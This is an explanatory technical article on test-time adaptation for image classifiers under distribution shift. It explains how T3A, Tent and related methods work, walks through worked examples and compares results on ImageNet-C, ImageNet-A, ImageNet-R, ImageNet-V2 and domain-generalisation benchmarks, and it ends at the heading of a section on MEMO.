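# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift: how T3A and MEMO work and how their gains are measured

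## Adapting a trained classifier to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model, or its predictions, while the model is in use, using no new data except the unlabelled inputs it receives. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign the object in a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. These classifiers can be very accurate on pictures that resemble their training data and much worse on others, such as photographs taken in fog, objects against an odd background, or drawings. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) surveys more than 400 papers on test-time adaptation and dates the start of modern work to about 2020.

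*Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduced T3A, which rebuilds the network's last layer from test images and leaves the other layers unchanged. MEMO (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) instead adjusts the whole network to a single test image.

Researchers commonly test adaptation methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million labelled images for training and 50,000 for validation. Papers usually report accuracy on the validation images, so these serve as the ordinary test set. The base model, meaning the trained model before any adaptation, is usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

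### From image to probabilities

It helps to cut the classifier in two. The feature extractor is everything except the last layer, and it turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$, the image's feature. The classifier head is the last layer. It holds one weight vector $\omega_k$ for each class $k$ and scores the feature against each of them with a dot product, $z\cdot\omega_k$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

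$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z\cdot\omega_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z\cdot\omega_j)}$$

Iwasawa and Matsuo describe each weight vector as a template for its class. The templates were fitted to the original training data, so they may not suit the features of shifted images.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and truck, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2), and an image has the feature (2, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model predicts "cat".

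Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy in the example is 0.83, using natural logarithms. For three classes, the highest possible value is 1.10, when all are equally likely, and the lowest is zero, when one class has all the probability. Doubling the feature to (4, 2) raises the probability of "cat" to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44, but the answer is still "cat". A model can therefore get more confident without getting more accurate, which matters because several of the methods below work by lowering entropy.

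### What an adaptation method may use

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) defines a strict form of the problem, called fully test-time adaptation, in which the method has only the trained model and the unlabelled test images. It does not use the training data because the model's owner may withhold them for privacy or profit, and even when they are available, processing them again during use may take too much computation.

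The model also has limited time to answer. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, one image arrives and the model must label it immediately. Iwasawa and Matsuo argue that a deployed model usually has to be right at that moment, and that correcting an answer later is pointless. Many methods relax this requirement a little by waiting for a batch of perhaps 64 images, then labelling them all before the next batch arrives.

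Older approaches to distribution shift either need images from the new setting in advance or do not use them at all. Domain adaptation trains on the labelled original data together with unlabelled examples from the new setting, which must be collected beforehand. A source-free variant drops the original data but still processes the full set of new images before making predictions. Domain generalisation uses no data from the new setting and instead trains on several known kinds of data, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, in the hope that the model will cope with an unknown one. Test-time adaptation requires no such preparation, and it can still use information from the test images.

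According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of methods assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation between input and label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, fog changes how a lighthouse looks in an image but not its correct label. Under this assumption, unlabelled test images contain information about what has changed. Labels would add no information about the change itself, but they would make it far easier to correct for.

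### Batch-normalisation adaptation and Tent

The simplest forerunner of T3A and MEMO works on batch normalisation, a type of layer found in most convolutional networks of the period. For each channel of its input, the layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. A normal deployment uses means and variances stored during training. If the test images are all noisy or blurred, the stored values no longer fit, and the later layers receive numbers in a range they did not meet in training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore recompute the means and variances from $n$ test images and mix them with the stored ones:

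$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

The same formula applies to the variances. It weights the stored values as if they came from $N$ training images. At $N=0$ the stored values have no effect, and as $N$ grows the layer returns to its normal behaviour. With $N=16$, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17, and Schneider and colleagues found that even this helped a ResNet-50 on artificially corrupted photographs. Without the stored values, the adapted model needed about eight images to beat the unadapted one. Using all 50,000 images of a given corruption raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, with no labels and no further training. The method depends on the images having something in common. When they shuffled the corruptions together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

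Tent starts from the same recomputed statistics, with $N=0$, and adds a learning step. For each batch, it computes the average entropy of the network's predictions and takes one step of gradient descent on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ to lower that entropy. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Wang and colleagues restrict the update because a single prediction can reach zero entropy just by putting all its probability on whichever class already leads. Sharing a small set of parameters across a batch makes this harder. When Tent updated the full model, it never improved on the unadapted one. The restricted form reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone.

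Wang and colleagues justify minimising entropy by showing, on corrupted small images, that confident predictions are more often correct. That result describes an unchanged model, so it does not show that making a model more confident makes it more accurate. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy and the change in the model's loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22. In the same paper, Tent raised the error rate of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when it was tested on photographed house numbers, while a domain-adaptation method with access to both sets of images reached 38.7%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two later methods that try to make the entropy signal safer. EATA updates only on images whose entropy is below a threshold. SAR does the same and also steers the model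 towards flat regions of the entropy surface, where a small change in the parameters has little effect on entropy.

### Resetting the model or carrying changes forward

Methods also differ in whether they keep changes to the model after a prediction. Episodic adaptation returns the model to its original state after each image or batch, while online adaptation keeps the changes and builds on them. MEMO is episodic and T3A is online. Batch-normalisation adaptation computes new statistics for every batch and carries nothing forward. Tent can run either way, but by default it makes its predictions for a batch before updating the model. An episodic run therefore has to pass each batch through the network a second time, so that the update affects the predictions before the reset discards it.

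Online adaptation keeps its updates from one batch to the next, so it can learn from more images. With batches of 64, a pass through 30,000 images gives 469 updates. But a bad early update also persists, and the final score depends on the order of the images. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) therefore fixed the order throughout their comparison in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Some papers also report an offline mode, where the method processes the whole test set before giving any final predictions. This lowers Tent's error on ImageNet-C from 44.0% to 42.3%, but the method can no longer give final predictions as each batch arrives.

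Error rates in the same table can come from methods that adapt using very different amounts of test data. In the ImageNet experiments of Zhang and colleagues, MEMO adapts to one image at a time, Tent to 64 and the main version of batch-normalisation adaptation to 256. The paper states this clearly, but a reader who looks only at the error rates could easily miss it.

### Four shifted versions of ImageNet

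ImageNet-C is a synthetic dataset, introduced by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths each, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. Results are summarised as the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, the model's errors are summed over the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. Because it is measured relative to AlexNet, a change in mCE generally differs in size from the change in accuracy. When Schneider and colleagues adapted their ResNet-50, mCE fell by 14.5 while accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points.

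Within each of those 75 copies, every image has the same defect, which suits any method that pools information across a batch. The other three sets contain pictures that people found and selected, which share no single defect. Yu and colleagues tested other image collections and found that batch-normalisation adaptation and its derivatives do less well on natural shifts than on corruptions.

ImageNet-A is a collection of ordinary photographs chosen because a classifier fails on them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50 models. They removed a picture if either model classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat,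 could appear, and picked clear, single-object images by hand. For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the limit on confusions reduced those to 1,452, and the hand selection left 80. The full set has 7,500 images, on which the researchers estimate their own accuracy at about 90%.

This filter affects every ImageNet-A result. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 had an error of 100.0%, so no change to the model could make its accuracy visibly worse. A small gain for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence for any particular method. Other architectures start with slightly higher accuracy, and DenseNet-121, an early one, gets about 2%. The 15% cap probably also makes entropy minimisation less effective, because lowering entropy tends to favour the leading class, which is wrong for a ResNet-50 on these images.

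ImageNet-R (R for renditions) changes the style of the picture. ImageNet's original annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead collected renditions, searching mainly Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and for embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and sculptures. Paid crowd workers picked out the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students then checked the labels by hand. The dataset has 30,000 images in 200 classes. The images were selected without using a classifier, so the only built-in handicap for a ResNet-50 is the unfamiliar styles.

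ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an evaluator has to decide whether the model may predict the other 800. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts predictions on ImageNet-R to its 200 classes and compares them with predictions on ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200. This comparison is sensible because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still uses both sets, along with ImageNet-C.

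Unlike the other test sets, ImageNet-V2 was meant to have no distribution shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, using Flickr images from a similar period and giving crowd workers the same kind of task. The set has 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. The size of the drop depends heavily on selection frequency, the share of workers who chose a given image as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues built three versions from one pool of candidates. The main version, MatchedFrequency, follows the selection frequencies of the original validation images, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower on a version restricted to images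 with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher on a version made of the images with the highest frequencies.

Researchers disagree about how much of the main drop comes from a real shift. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured the selection frequencies, corrected for a statistical bias in the matching, and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points in their version of the comparison remained unexplained. The remainder does not appear to be detectable from a batch of images. Schneider and colleagues found no systematic change in feature statistics to correct, and Wang and colleagues report that Tent does not help. Chance also matters because the set is small, and a single accuracy figure has a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either way.

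### Three ways to state a gain

If adaptation lowers the error on a shifted test set from $e_0$ to $e_1$, the simplest measure of the gain is the difference $e_0-e_1$ in percentage points. Dividing by the starting error, $(e_0-e_1)/e_0$, gives the share of errors removed. Tent lowers the error from 49.9% with recomputed statistics to 44.0%, a gain of 5.9 points, or 11.8% of the errors. The two measures can rank results differently, because a gain of two points removes 2% of the errors of a model that starts at 100% error and 10% of the errors of one that starts at 20%.

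A third measure is the change in the gap between accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and accuracy on the shifted set. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the ordinary images should come from the same 200 classes as the shifted set. The gap has a drawback, which appears in the ImageNet-R results reported by Hendrycks and colleagues. They compare ways of training a ResNet-50 without test-time adaptation, but the gap is calculated in the same way. DeepAugment and AugMix alter the training images, while adversarial training uses images with small worst-case distortions.

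| ResNet-50 training | Error, ordinary images (%) | Error, ImageNet-R (%) | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | – | – | 56.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 10.7 | 16.7% | 45.2 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | −4.7 | −7.4% | 43.5 |

Of the three models, the adversarially trained one has the smallest gap but the highest error rate on both ordinary photographs and renditions. Its gap is smaller because adversarial training raised the error rate more on photographs than on renditions. A change in the gap therefore means little without both error rates.

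With test-time adaptation, it also matters whether the method was run on the ordinary images. If the ordinary accuracy is that of the unadapted model, the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy shrinks by exactly the gain on shifted images in percentage points, so reporting the gap adds no information. Only running the adapted model on both sets can show whether it improved accuracy on shifted images but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones.

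## How T3A rebuilds the last layer from test features

T3A leaves the feature extractor unchanged and replaces the weight vectors in the classifier head. Each class's new vector, called a prototype, is an average of the features of test images that the original head assigned to that class. Earlier prototype methods averaged a few correctly labelled examples of each class. A deployed model has no such examples, so Iwasawa and Matsuo use pseudo-labels, the model's own predicted classes, instead. T3A uses no loss function or gradient descent.

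### From support sets to new class weights

For each class $k$, T3A keeps a support set $S^k$, which is a list of vectors of length one. Before any test image arrives, the set contains only the class's original weight vector, scaled to unit length:

$$S^k_0=\left\{\frac{\omega_k}{\lVert\omega_k\rVert}\right\}$$

This scaling already changes the classifier slightly. In the original head, a class with a long weight vector gets higher scores for any feature that points in roughly the same direction, and T3A removes that advantage.

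When a test image arrives, the network computes its feature $z$, and the original head supplies the pseudo-label $\hat y$, the class with the highest score $z\cdot\omega_k$. T3A scales the feature to unit length and adds it to the support set of that one class:

$$S^k_t=\begin{cases}S^k_{t-1}\cup\left\{\dfrac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}\right\} & \text{if } \hat y=k\\[2mm] S^k_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

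Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, so T3A then removes the members for which the original head's predictions were least certain. It ranks each class's members by the entropy of those predictions, and a setting called $M$ controls how many stay.

T3A's filter is best read as keeping the $M$ lowest-entropy members of each set, although the published formula literally implies something else. The formula keeps members whose entropy is at most $\alpha_k$, defined as the $M$-th largest entropy in the set, so $M=1$ would keep everything and larger values would remove more. But Iwasawa and Matsuo describe $M$ in their experiments section as the number of supports to keep, and they list "keep all" as a separate option. Jang, Chung and Chung (2022), who reran T3A from its released code for *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information*, repeat the formula but also describe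 $M$ as the number of support examples per class.

Under that reading, a member that drops out can never qualify again, because its entropy is fixed and new members can only make the cut-off stricter. Over time, each set fills up with the images the model has classified most confidently. The original weight vector can drop out too.

T3A then averages what is left and uses the averages, or centroids, as the new head:

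$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S^k_t|}\sum_{s\in S^k_t}s,\qquad \text{prediction}=\arg\max_k\; z\cdot c_k$$

With a plain dot product, the length of $c_k$ affects which class is predicted, but the length of $z$ does not. The average of unit vectors has length close to one when they point in similar directions, and is shorter when they are scattered because they partly cancel. A class with scattered supports therefore gets lower scores. Jang and colleagues instead compare features with centroids by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The two rules can give different predictions, as the example below shows.

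If images arrive in a batch, T3A adds all of them to the support sets before it predicts any, so each image contributes to a prototype used to classify it. The pseudo-labels always come from the original head, not the adjusted one. Wrongly labelled features can accumulate in a support set, but they cannot make later pseudo-labels worse. Many self-training methods instead update the same model that produces their next pseudo-labels, so one mistake can lead to more.

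T3A adds little computation, only one more pass through the last layer, and needs no change to training. In the code that the researchers' laboratory, matsuolab, published on GitHub, T3A is a separate command that runs on an already trained model. Iwasawa and Matsuo acknowledge that because the head can change with any new image, developers cannot fully test its behaviour before deployment.

### A worked example

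In a two-class example, the head weights are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2. Each support set already has one earlier test feature, (0.95, −0.31) for class 1 and (0.5, 0.866) for class 2, and $M$ is large enough to keep everything. A new image of class 2 has the feature (0.6, 0.55). The original head scores it 0.60 for class 1 and 0.55 for class 2, so the pseudo-label is wrong.

T3A scales the feature to (0.737, 0.676) and adds it to the set for class 1. The two centroids are then

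$$c_1=(0.896,\,0.122),\qquad c_2=(0.25,\,0.933)$$

and the scores are 0.60 for class 1 and 0.66 for class 2. The final answer is class 2, which is correct.

The correction needed both earlier features. The one in class 2's set turned the class 2 prototype towards the new image, and the one in class 1's set turned the class 1 prototype away from it. Adding the image to the wrong set raised the score for class 1 from 0.50 to 0.60, which worked against the correction.

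The feature also stays in class 1's set after T3A classifies the image correctly. Suppose more class-2 images arrive with the same feature. The original head assigns each of them to class 1, so each one moves class 1's prototype further towards class 2. The table gives the scores for each new image, first with plain averages and then with centroids scaled to unit length, which is equivalent to cosine similarity.

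| Identical class-2 images so far | Plain averages: class 1 / class 2 | Answer | Unit-length centroids: class 1 / class 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 / 0.663 | Class 2 (correct) | 0.669 / 0.687 | Class 2 (correct) |
| 2 | 0.657 / 0.663 | Class 2 (correct) | 0.734 / 0.687 | Class 1 (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.688 / 0.663 | Class 1 (wrong) | 0.764 / 0.687 | Class 1 (wrong) |

With plain averages, T3A corrects two images before accumulated errors prevent it from correcting more. With unit-length centroids, it corrects only one. After ten of these images, the errors also make T3A with plain averages misclassify a class-2 image that the original head classified correctly. The image has the feature (0.55, 0.6) and scores 0.75 for class 1 and 0.74 for class 2.

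The entropy filter would prevent this. The mislabelled feature lies almost on the boundary between the classes, so its entropy is 0.69, practically the maximum for two classes. The other two features in class 1's set have entropies of 0.58 and 0.53. With $M=2$, T3A drops the mislabelled feature each time it appears, keeps the score for class 1 at 0.50, and classifies every copy of the image correctly.

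But the filter only helps if the model is unsure when it is wrong, and distribution shift can also produce confident mistakes. If a class-2 image has a feature that points even further from class 2 than (0.95, −0.31) does, it passes the filter and pushes out a real class-1 image. With $M=1$, its feature alone would become the class-1 prototype.

### The original tests

Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on four image datasets used in domain generalisation research. Each dataset has four parts, called domains, which differ in style or origin.

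| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |

The researchers trained a model on three domains and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until every domain had been the test domain. They used DomainBed, a standard software framework for such tests. Their base model was a ResNet-50 trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimises the average error on them. They tried six values of $M$, from 1 to "keep all", and chose among them using held-out images from the training domains, without test labels.

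T3A raised average accuracy over the four datasets from 68.6% to 70.1%. It gained 2.3 percentage points on VLCS, 1.7 on PACS, 1.9 on OfficeHome and 0.5 on TerraIncognita. Within TerraIncognita, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 41.5% at one camera location and fell from 50.4% to 48.6% at another.

The base model in this comparison was somewhat weak. Earlier published results for the same training method average 69.0%, and on PACS they reach 85.5%, compared with 83.6% in Iwasawa and Matsuo's reproduction. T3A's 85.3% on PACS is therefore about level with what other researchers got without adaptation. Iwasawa and Matsuo report that their baseline is lower, and the comparison with and without T3A is still fair because both figures come from the same trained models. But the lower baseline weakens the claim that T3A beats most domain-generalisation methods, since that claim compares results from different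 training runs.

To check that the average gain was not due to chance, Iwasawa and Matsuo ran a paired t-test on 48 pairs of accuracies, from four datasets, four test domains in each and three random seeds. They report $p\le 0.01$. The test assumes that the 48 differences are independent, but they are not. The three runs on a domain share most of their test images, so a domain that suits T3A will raise the gain in all three. Models tested on different domains of the same dataset also share two of their three training domains. The evidence probably amounts to closer to 16 independent comparisons than 48, or possibly even fewer. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than the p-value implies. The test also covers only the average gain, so it cannot establish a gain on each dataset.

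The results with other networks are more persuasive. The researchers tried ten, including ResNets, large convolutional networks called Big Transfer, several vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention. The average gain ranged from 0.6 points for one vision transformer to 2.2 for MLP-Mixer. Accuracy rose in 38 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset and fell in the other two, both on TerraIncognita. T3A has an advantage over Tent here, because Tent in its original form needs batch-normalisation layers that many of these networks do not have. The choice of network still mattered much more than adaptation. The best one, a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer, averaged 75.1% with no adaptation, 7.8 points above the ResNet-50 in the same comparison.

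Iwasawa and Matsuo also tested whether the gain depends on how the base model was trained. For each test domain, they applied T3A to 60 models trained with different settings. They call the method robust because the "third-quarter quantile" of the improvement is often above zero. If this means the 75th percentile, a value above zero shows only that at least a quarter of the models improved, which is a weak form of robustness.

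### Averages compared with gradient descent

Iwasawa and Matsuo suggest that T3A works because its prototypes follow the test features, which moves the boundaries between classes away from regions where many features lie and makes predictions less ambiguous. They did measure lower entropy with T3A on the unseen domains. But lower entropy cannot be the whole explanation, because they also tested a version of Tent that changes only the classifier head, using gradient descent to lower entropy directly, and its average accuracy was 67.6%, one point below the unadapted model.

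Zhang and Chen (2022) point out in *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* that DomainBed freezes batch-normalisation layers during training. This rules out the usual forms of Tent and batch-normalisation adaptation, so Iwasawa and Matsuo ran a second set of tests on ResNets with normal batch normalisation. These tests give a cleaner comparison of ways to adjust the head. The table shows accuracy in percent.

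| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| T3A | 76.0 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Head retrained on pseudo-labels | 73.3 | 84.7 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 67.9 |
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 71.3 | 85.8 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 66.5 |
| Tent | 75.4 | 87.0 | 66.9 | 42.6 | 68.0 |

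T3A still has the best average, but it gains only 0.7 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.6 with a ResNet-18. On TerraIncognita it lowers accuracy from 45.8% to 44.6% with the ResNet-50 and from 41.7% to 39.5% with the ResNet-18.

The method in the third row of the table also changes only the head and relies on the model's own predictions. It uses gradient descent to fit the head to test images whose predicted class has a probability above 0.9, which on average has almost no benefit. Averaging therefore seems to be a better way to use pseudo-labels than retraining, at least on three of the four datasets. On TerraIncognita, retraining helps with both ResNets, while T3A does harm.

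Poor pseudo-labels are a likely reason for T3A's trouble on TerraIncognita. The original head is right less than half the time there, so most features in the support sets have the wrong label before filtering. But accuracy alone does not predict the gain, because the ResNet-50 is considerably less accurate on VLCS than on PACS, yet T3A helps more on VLCS.

On PACS, Tent gains 2.9 points and T3A only 1.0. Moving from photographs to sketches or cartoons changes colour and texture throughout the image. Tent can adjust for this in every batch-normalisation layer, whereas T3A uses the network's final features as they are. When the researchers choose the settings using test labels, Tent's average is about the same as T3A's on the ResNet-18 (64.7% against 64.6%) but still lower on the ResNet-50 (68.1% against 68.8%).

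### How much a better head could achieve

T3A cannot repair the features, so it can only help if they still contain enough information to separate the classes. To test this, Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained the head on labelled images from the test domain with the feature extractor fixed. They also retrained the whole network on the same labels. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation frozen, alongside T3A's results on the same kind of model.

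| Dataset | No adaptation (%) | T3A (%) | Head retrained with labels (%) | Whole network retrained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 84.7 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.5 | 89.8 | 94.2 |
| OfficeHome | 64.4 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 76.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 45.4 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 84.3 |

The paper's main example is VLCS, where a new head improves accuracy nearly as much as a new network does. The text gives the starting accuracy as 72.5%, but the results tables give 75.5%, so the new head probably adds 7.4 points, not 10.4.

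These figures show that a better linear head exists for the same features, but not that a method can find it without labels, so they are best read as a rough upper bound for T3A. Retraining with labels can place the class boundaries wherever they best separate the true classes. T3A has to rely on predicted classes, and it can only use averages of the features assigned to each one.

By this measure, T3A gets about half of the available improvement on OfficeHome, more than a third on VLCS, a tenth on PACS and only 2% on TerraIncognita, even though a new head would help most on TerraIncognita, by 26 points. The features from its camera photographs are good enough for a much more accurate classifier, but the original head's pseudo-labels are too inaccurate for T3A to find it.

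The accuracy of the head retrained with labels is not a strict ceiling, because T3A beat it on two of OfficeHome's four domains, scoring 60.2% against 58.1% on art and 76.2% against 73.8% on real photographs. With 65 classes, each domain has few labelled images per class, and the retrained head may have overfitted to them, while T3A changes the head less.

### What other researchers found when they reran T3A

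Papers by Zhang and Chen and by Jang and colleagues each ran T3A on the same four datasets as a baseline for their own methods. The table shows their results beside the original ones, as percentage-point changes from the unadapted model. Some rows use CORAL, a training method that makes the covariances of the features similar across the training domains.

| Test | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
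|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Batch normalisation frozen** | | | | | |
| Iwasawa and Matsuo, ResNet-50, ERM | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Iwasawa and Matsuo, ResNet-50, CORAL | +0.9 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Zhang and Chen, ResNet-50, ERM | +1.8 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Zhang and Chen, ResNet-50, CORAL | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| **Batch normalisation kept** | | | | | |
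| Iwasawa and Matsuo, ResNet-18, ERM | +1.5 | +1.9 | +1.4 | −2.2 | +0.6 |
| Iwasawa and Matsuo, ResNet-50, ERM | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Jang and colleagues, ResNet-18, ERM | +2.4 | +1.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Jang and colleagues, ResNet-50, ERM | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

T3A raised average accuracy in every row, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. It also raised accuracy on VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome in every row, although many of these gains are no larger than the uncertainty of a single result. For example, Zhang and Chen's figure for T3A on VLCS with ERM has a standard error of 1.6 points. On TerraIncognita, T3A lowered accuracy in five of the eight rows, including all four with batch normalisation kept. The original figure of 1.5 points is the largest average gain, so about one point is a better guess for a new ResNet. The studies are not fully independent, because they share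 datasets and much of their software.

In Zhang and Chen's tests, T3A was the only one of four existing adaptation methods that raised average accuracy, and its gain was small. The others were a form of Tent; a method that retrains the whole network on pseudo-labels; and SHOT, which combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels and a term that keeps predictions spread over the classes. All three lowered the average, from 69.1% to between 65.1% and 68.1%.

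The gain can also disappear if training has already achieved what T3A would. In *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance*, Jin, Chu and colleagues (2022) assume that a change of domain alters the length of a feature vector but not the distribution of its directions within each class, so their training method, AIDGN, separates the classes by direction. Their model averaged 70.9% on the four datasets, and adding T3A or Tent did not raise that average. They attribute this to the model's compact, well-separated classes, which leave less uncertainty for adaptation to remove. This fits T3A, because its support sets also keep only the direction of each feature. If the directions have not shifted, averages of test features should point roughly where the trained weights already do.

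### Where averaging goes wrong

Jang and colleagues developed TAST, which starts from T3A's support sets. One of their ablations, TAST-N, isolates the averaging step. It builds the support sets as T3A does, but then finds the stored features closest to the test image, assigns each to its nearest prototype, and combines those assignments into a prediction, rather than comparing the image directly with the prototypes.

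With a ResNet-18, TAST-N raised the average accuracy from T3A's 65.4% to 65.8%, although it was about one point worse than T3A on VLCS. On TerraIncognita it raised accuracy from 40.2% to 41.9%, which is above the unadapted model's 40.6%. At least part of T3A's drop in accuracy on that dataset therefore comes from reducing a class to a single average, not just from bad pseudo-labels. Photographs of one species by day and by night might form two separate groups, with an average that represents neither. Iwasawa and Matsuo had suggested that an average might be too restrictive a summary of a class, and that a later method could keep all the reliable features instead.

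The full version of TAST also trains 20 small, randomly initialised modules on top of the frozen feature extractor and averages their predictions. This brought the ResNet-18 to 66.4%, one point above T3A. With a single module, TAST was slightly worse than T3A, so part of the benefit comes from averaging many predictions. Jang and colleagues warn that prototypes built from test images may work poorly when there are very many classes and small batches. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, meets the first condition.

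T3A leaves the features unchanged, which limits how much it can help on corrupted images. Jang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using only the most severe level of each corruption. These datasets apply the ImageNet-C corruptions to small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Method | Error, CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error, CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1 | 60.4 |
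| T3A | 26.7 | 58.3 |
| Tent | 14.0 | 39.0 |

T3A removes about two points of error on each dataset, while Tent removes 15 and 21. Noise and blur distort the outputs of the early layers, so much of the information about an image's class may be lost or scrambled before it reaches the head. Tent can correct the early layers, whereas T3A changes only the last. On the domain-generalisation datasets, however, Jang and colleagues found that T3A did better than Tent on average for both of their networks. The effect of changing particular layers therefore depends on the kind of shift.

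### The same idea in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image network and a text network, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vector of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose phrase has the closest vector.

The phrase vectors therefore serve as the weight vectors of a classifier head, and a method like T3A can adjust the result using test features. TDA (training-free dynamic adapter), a 2024 method, does this with a cache. For each class, the cache stores the features of a few test images that CLIP assigned to that class with low entropy. Once a class's places are full, a new image replaces the highest-entropy image there only if its own entropy is lower. This is essentially T3A's filter with a small $M$.

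The difference lies in what happens next. T3A averages the stored features and discards the original weights, except as one member of each average. TDA keeps the phrase vectors and adds a bonus for each similar feature in the cache. Leaving aside a second cache described below, the score for class $k$ is

$$s_k(z)=\lambda\,z\cdot t_k+\alpha\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=k}\exp\bigl(-\beta(1-z\cdot q_i)\bigr)$$

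Here $z$ is the feature of the new image, $t_k$ is the phrase vector for the class, and $q_i$ is a cached feature with pseudo-label $\hat y_i$. All three vectors have unit length. The factor $\lambda$ is CLIP's fixed scale, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the bonus shrinks as the new image becomes less similar to the cached one.

TDA's first cache keeps image features separate instead of averaging them, so it can represent several distinct groups of images within a class. A confident mistake can still enter the cache, as it can enter T3A's support sets, but it mainly affects similar images and does not move the prototype for the whole class. TDA also keeps a second cache of images on which CLIP was moderately uncertain, and uses them to lower the scores of some classes for similar images. This is meant to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels.

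## How MEMO adjusts the model to one image at a time

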